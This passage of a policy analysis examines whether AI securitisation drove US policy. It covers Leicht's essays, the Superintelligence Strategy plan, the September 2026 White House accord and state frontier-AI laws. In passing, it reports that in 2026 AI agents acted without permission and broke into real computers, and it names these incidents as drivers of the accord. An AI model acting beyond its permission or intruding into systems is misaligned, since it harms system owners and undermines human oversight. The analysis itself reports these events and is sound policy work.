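The defense assumes that presenting AI as a security threat is politically popular. Anton Leicht doubted this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which great powers would threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilizing AI. Leicht objected that the plan took for granted that security agencies would take charge of AI.

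He saw little evidence of securitization. Military contracts for AI made up a tiny part of the defense budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits, although he could easily have boasted about military strength. The technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to spend less and leave AI companies alone, while securitization would require money and intervention.

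Leicht thought the prediction was popular because it suited the people making it. Established AI developers could use government ties to keep out competitors, and defense contractors could win business. Safety advocates might hope that Republicans who would not regulate AI as a commercial product would agree to make it safe as a strategic one. This is the first premise of the defense, described as a tactic. Leicht accepted that the tactic could work but warned that it brings secrecy, weakens democratic control and is hard to reverse.

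He also allowed that an outside shock could change the politics, and several came in 2026. By the time he wrote *Locked Down*, the administration was delaying models and giving security agencies a role in reviewing them. Both essays can be right, since years of warnings about pathogens had not made this administration intervene, but models that could hack led it to do so within months.

The White House accord of September 2026 followed the same pattern. The larger events of that summer concerned hacking and agents that acted without permission: the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber abilities, and Hawley's investigation of OpenAI. The case for crediting the weapons frame is that the accord covers biosecurity and came soon after Anthropic's disclosures of biological misuse and Amodei's appeal to the UN Security Council.

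The timing supports the same conclusion. Trump's officials had heard about AI and bioweapons since taking office, but more than a year and a half passed without the weapons frame bringing about an accord. The new factor in 2026 was that AI systems broke into real computers.

The cyber and agent incidents therefore probably did more to bring about the accord than fear of weapons of mass destruction did. The weapons frame may still have shaped the accord's contents, because by 2026 companies had spent three years building tests and safeguards for biology and could easily promise to continue. They had made similar promises in the voluntary guidelines of July 2023, only a few months after the test-tube briefing. The Biden administration may have needed less persuading than Trump's.

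Neither agreement created a legal duty. Panjabi objects that the accord largely lets companies decide for themselves when a risk is serious, which resembles Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about thresholds. Binding duties on frontier developers in the United States still come mainly from the states. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, and its yearly audits start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).
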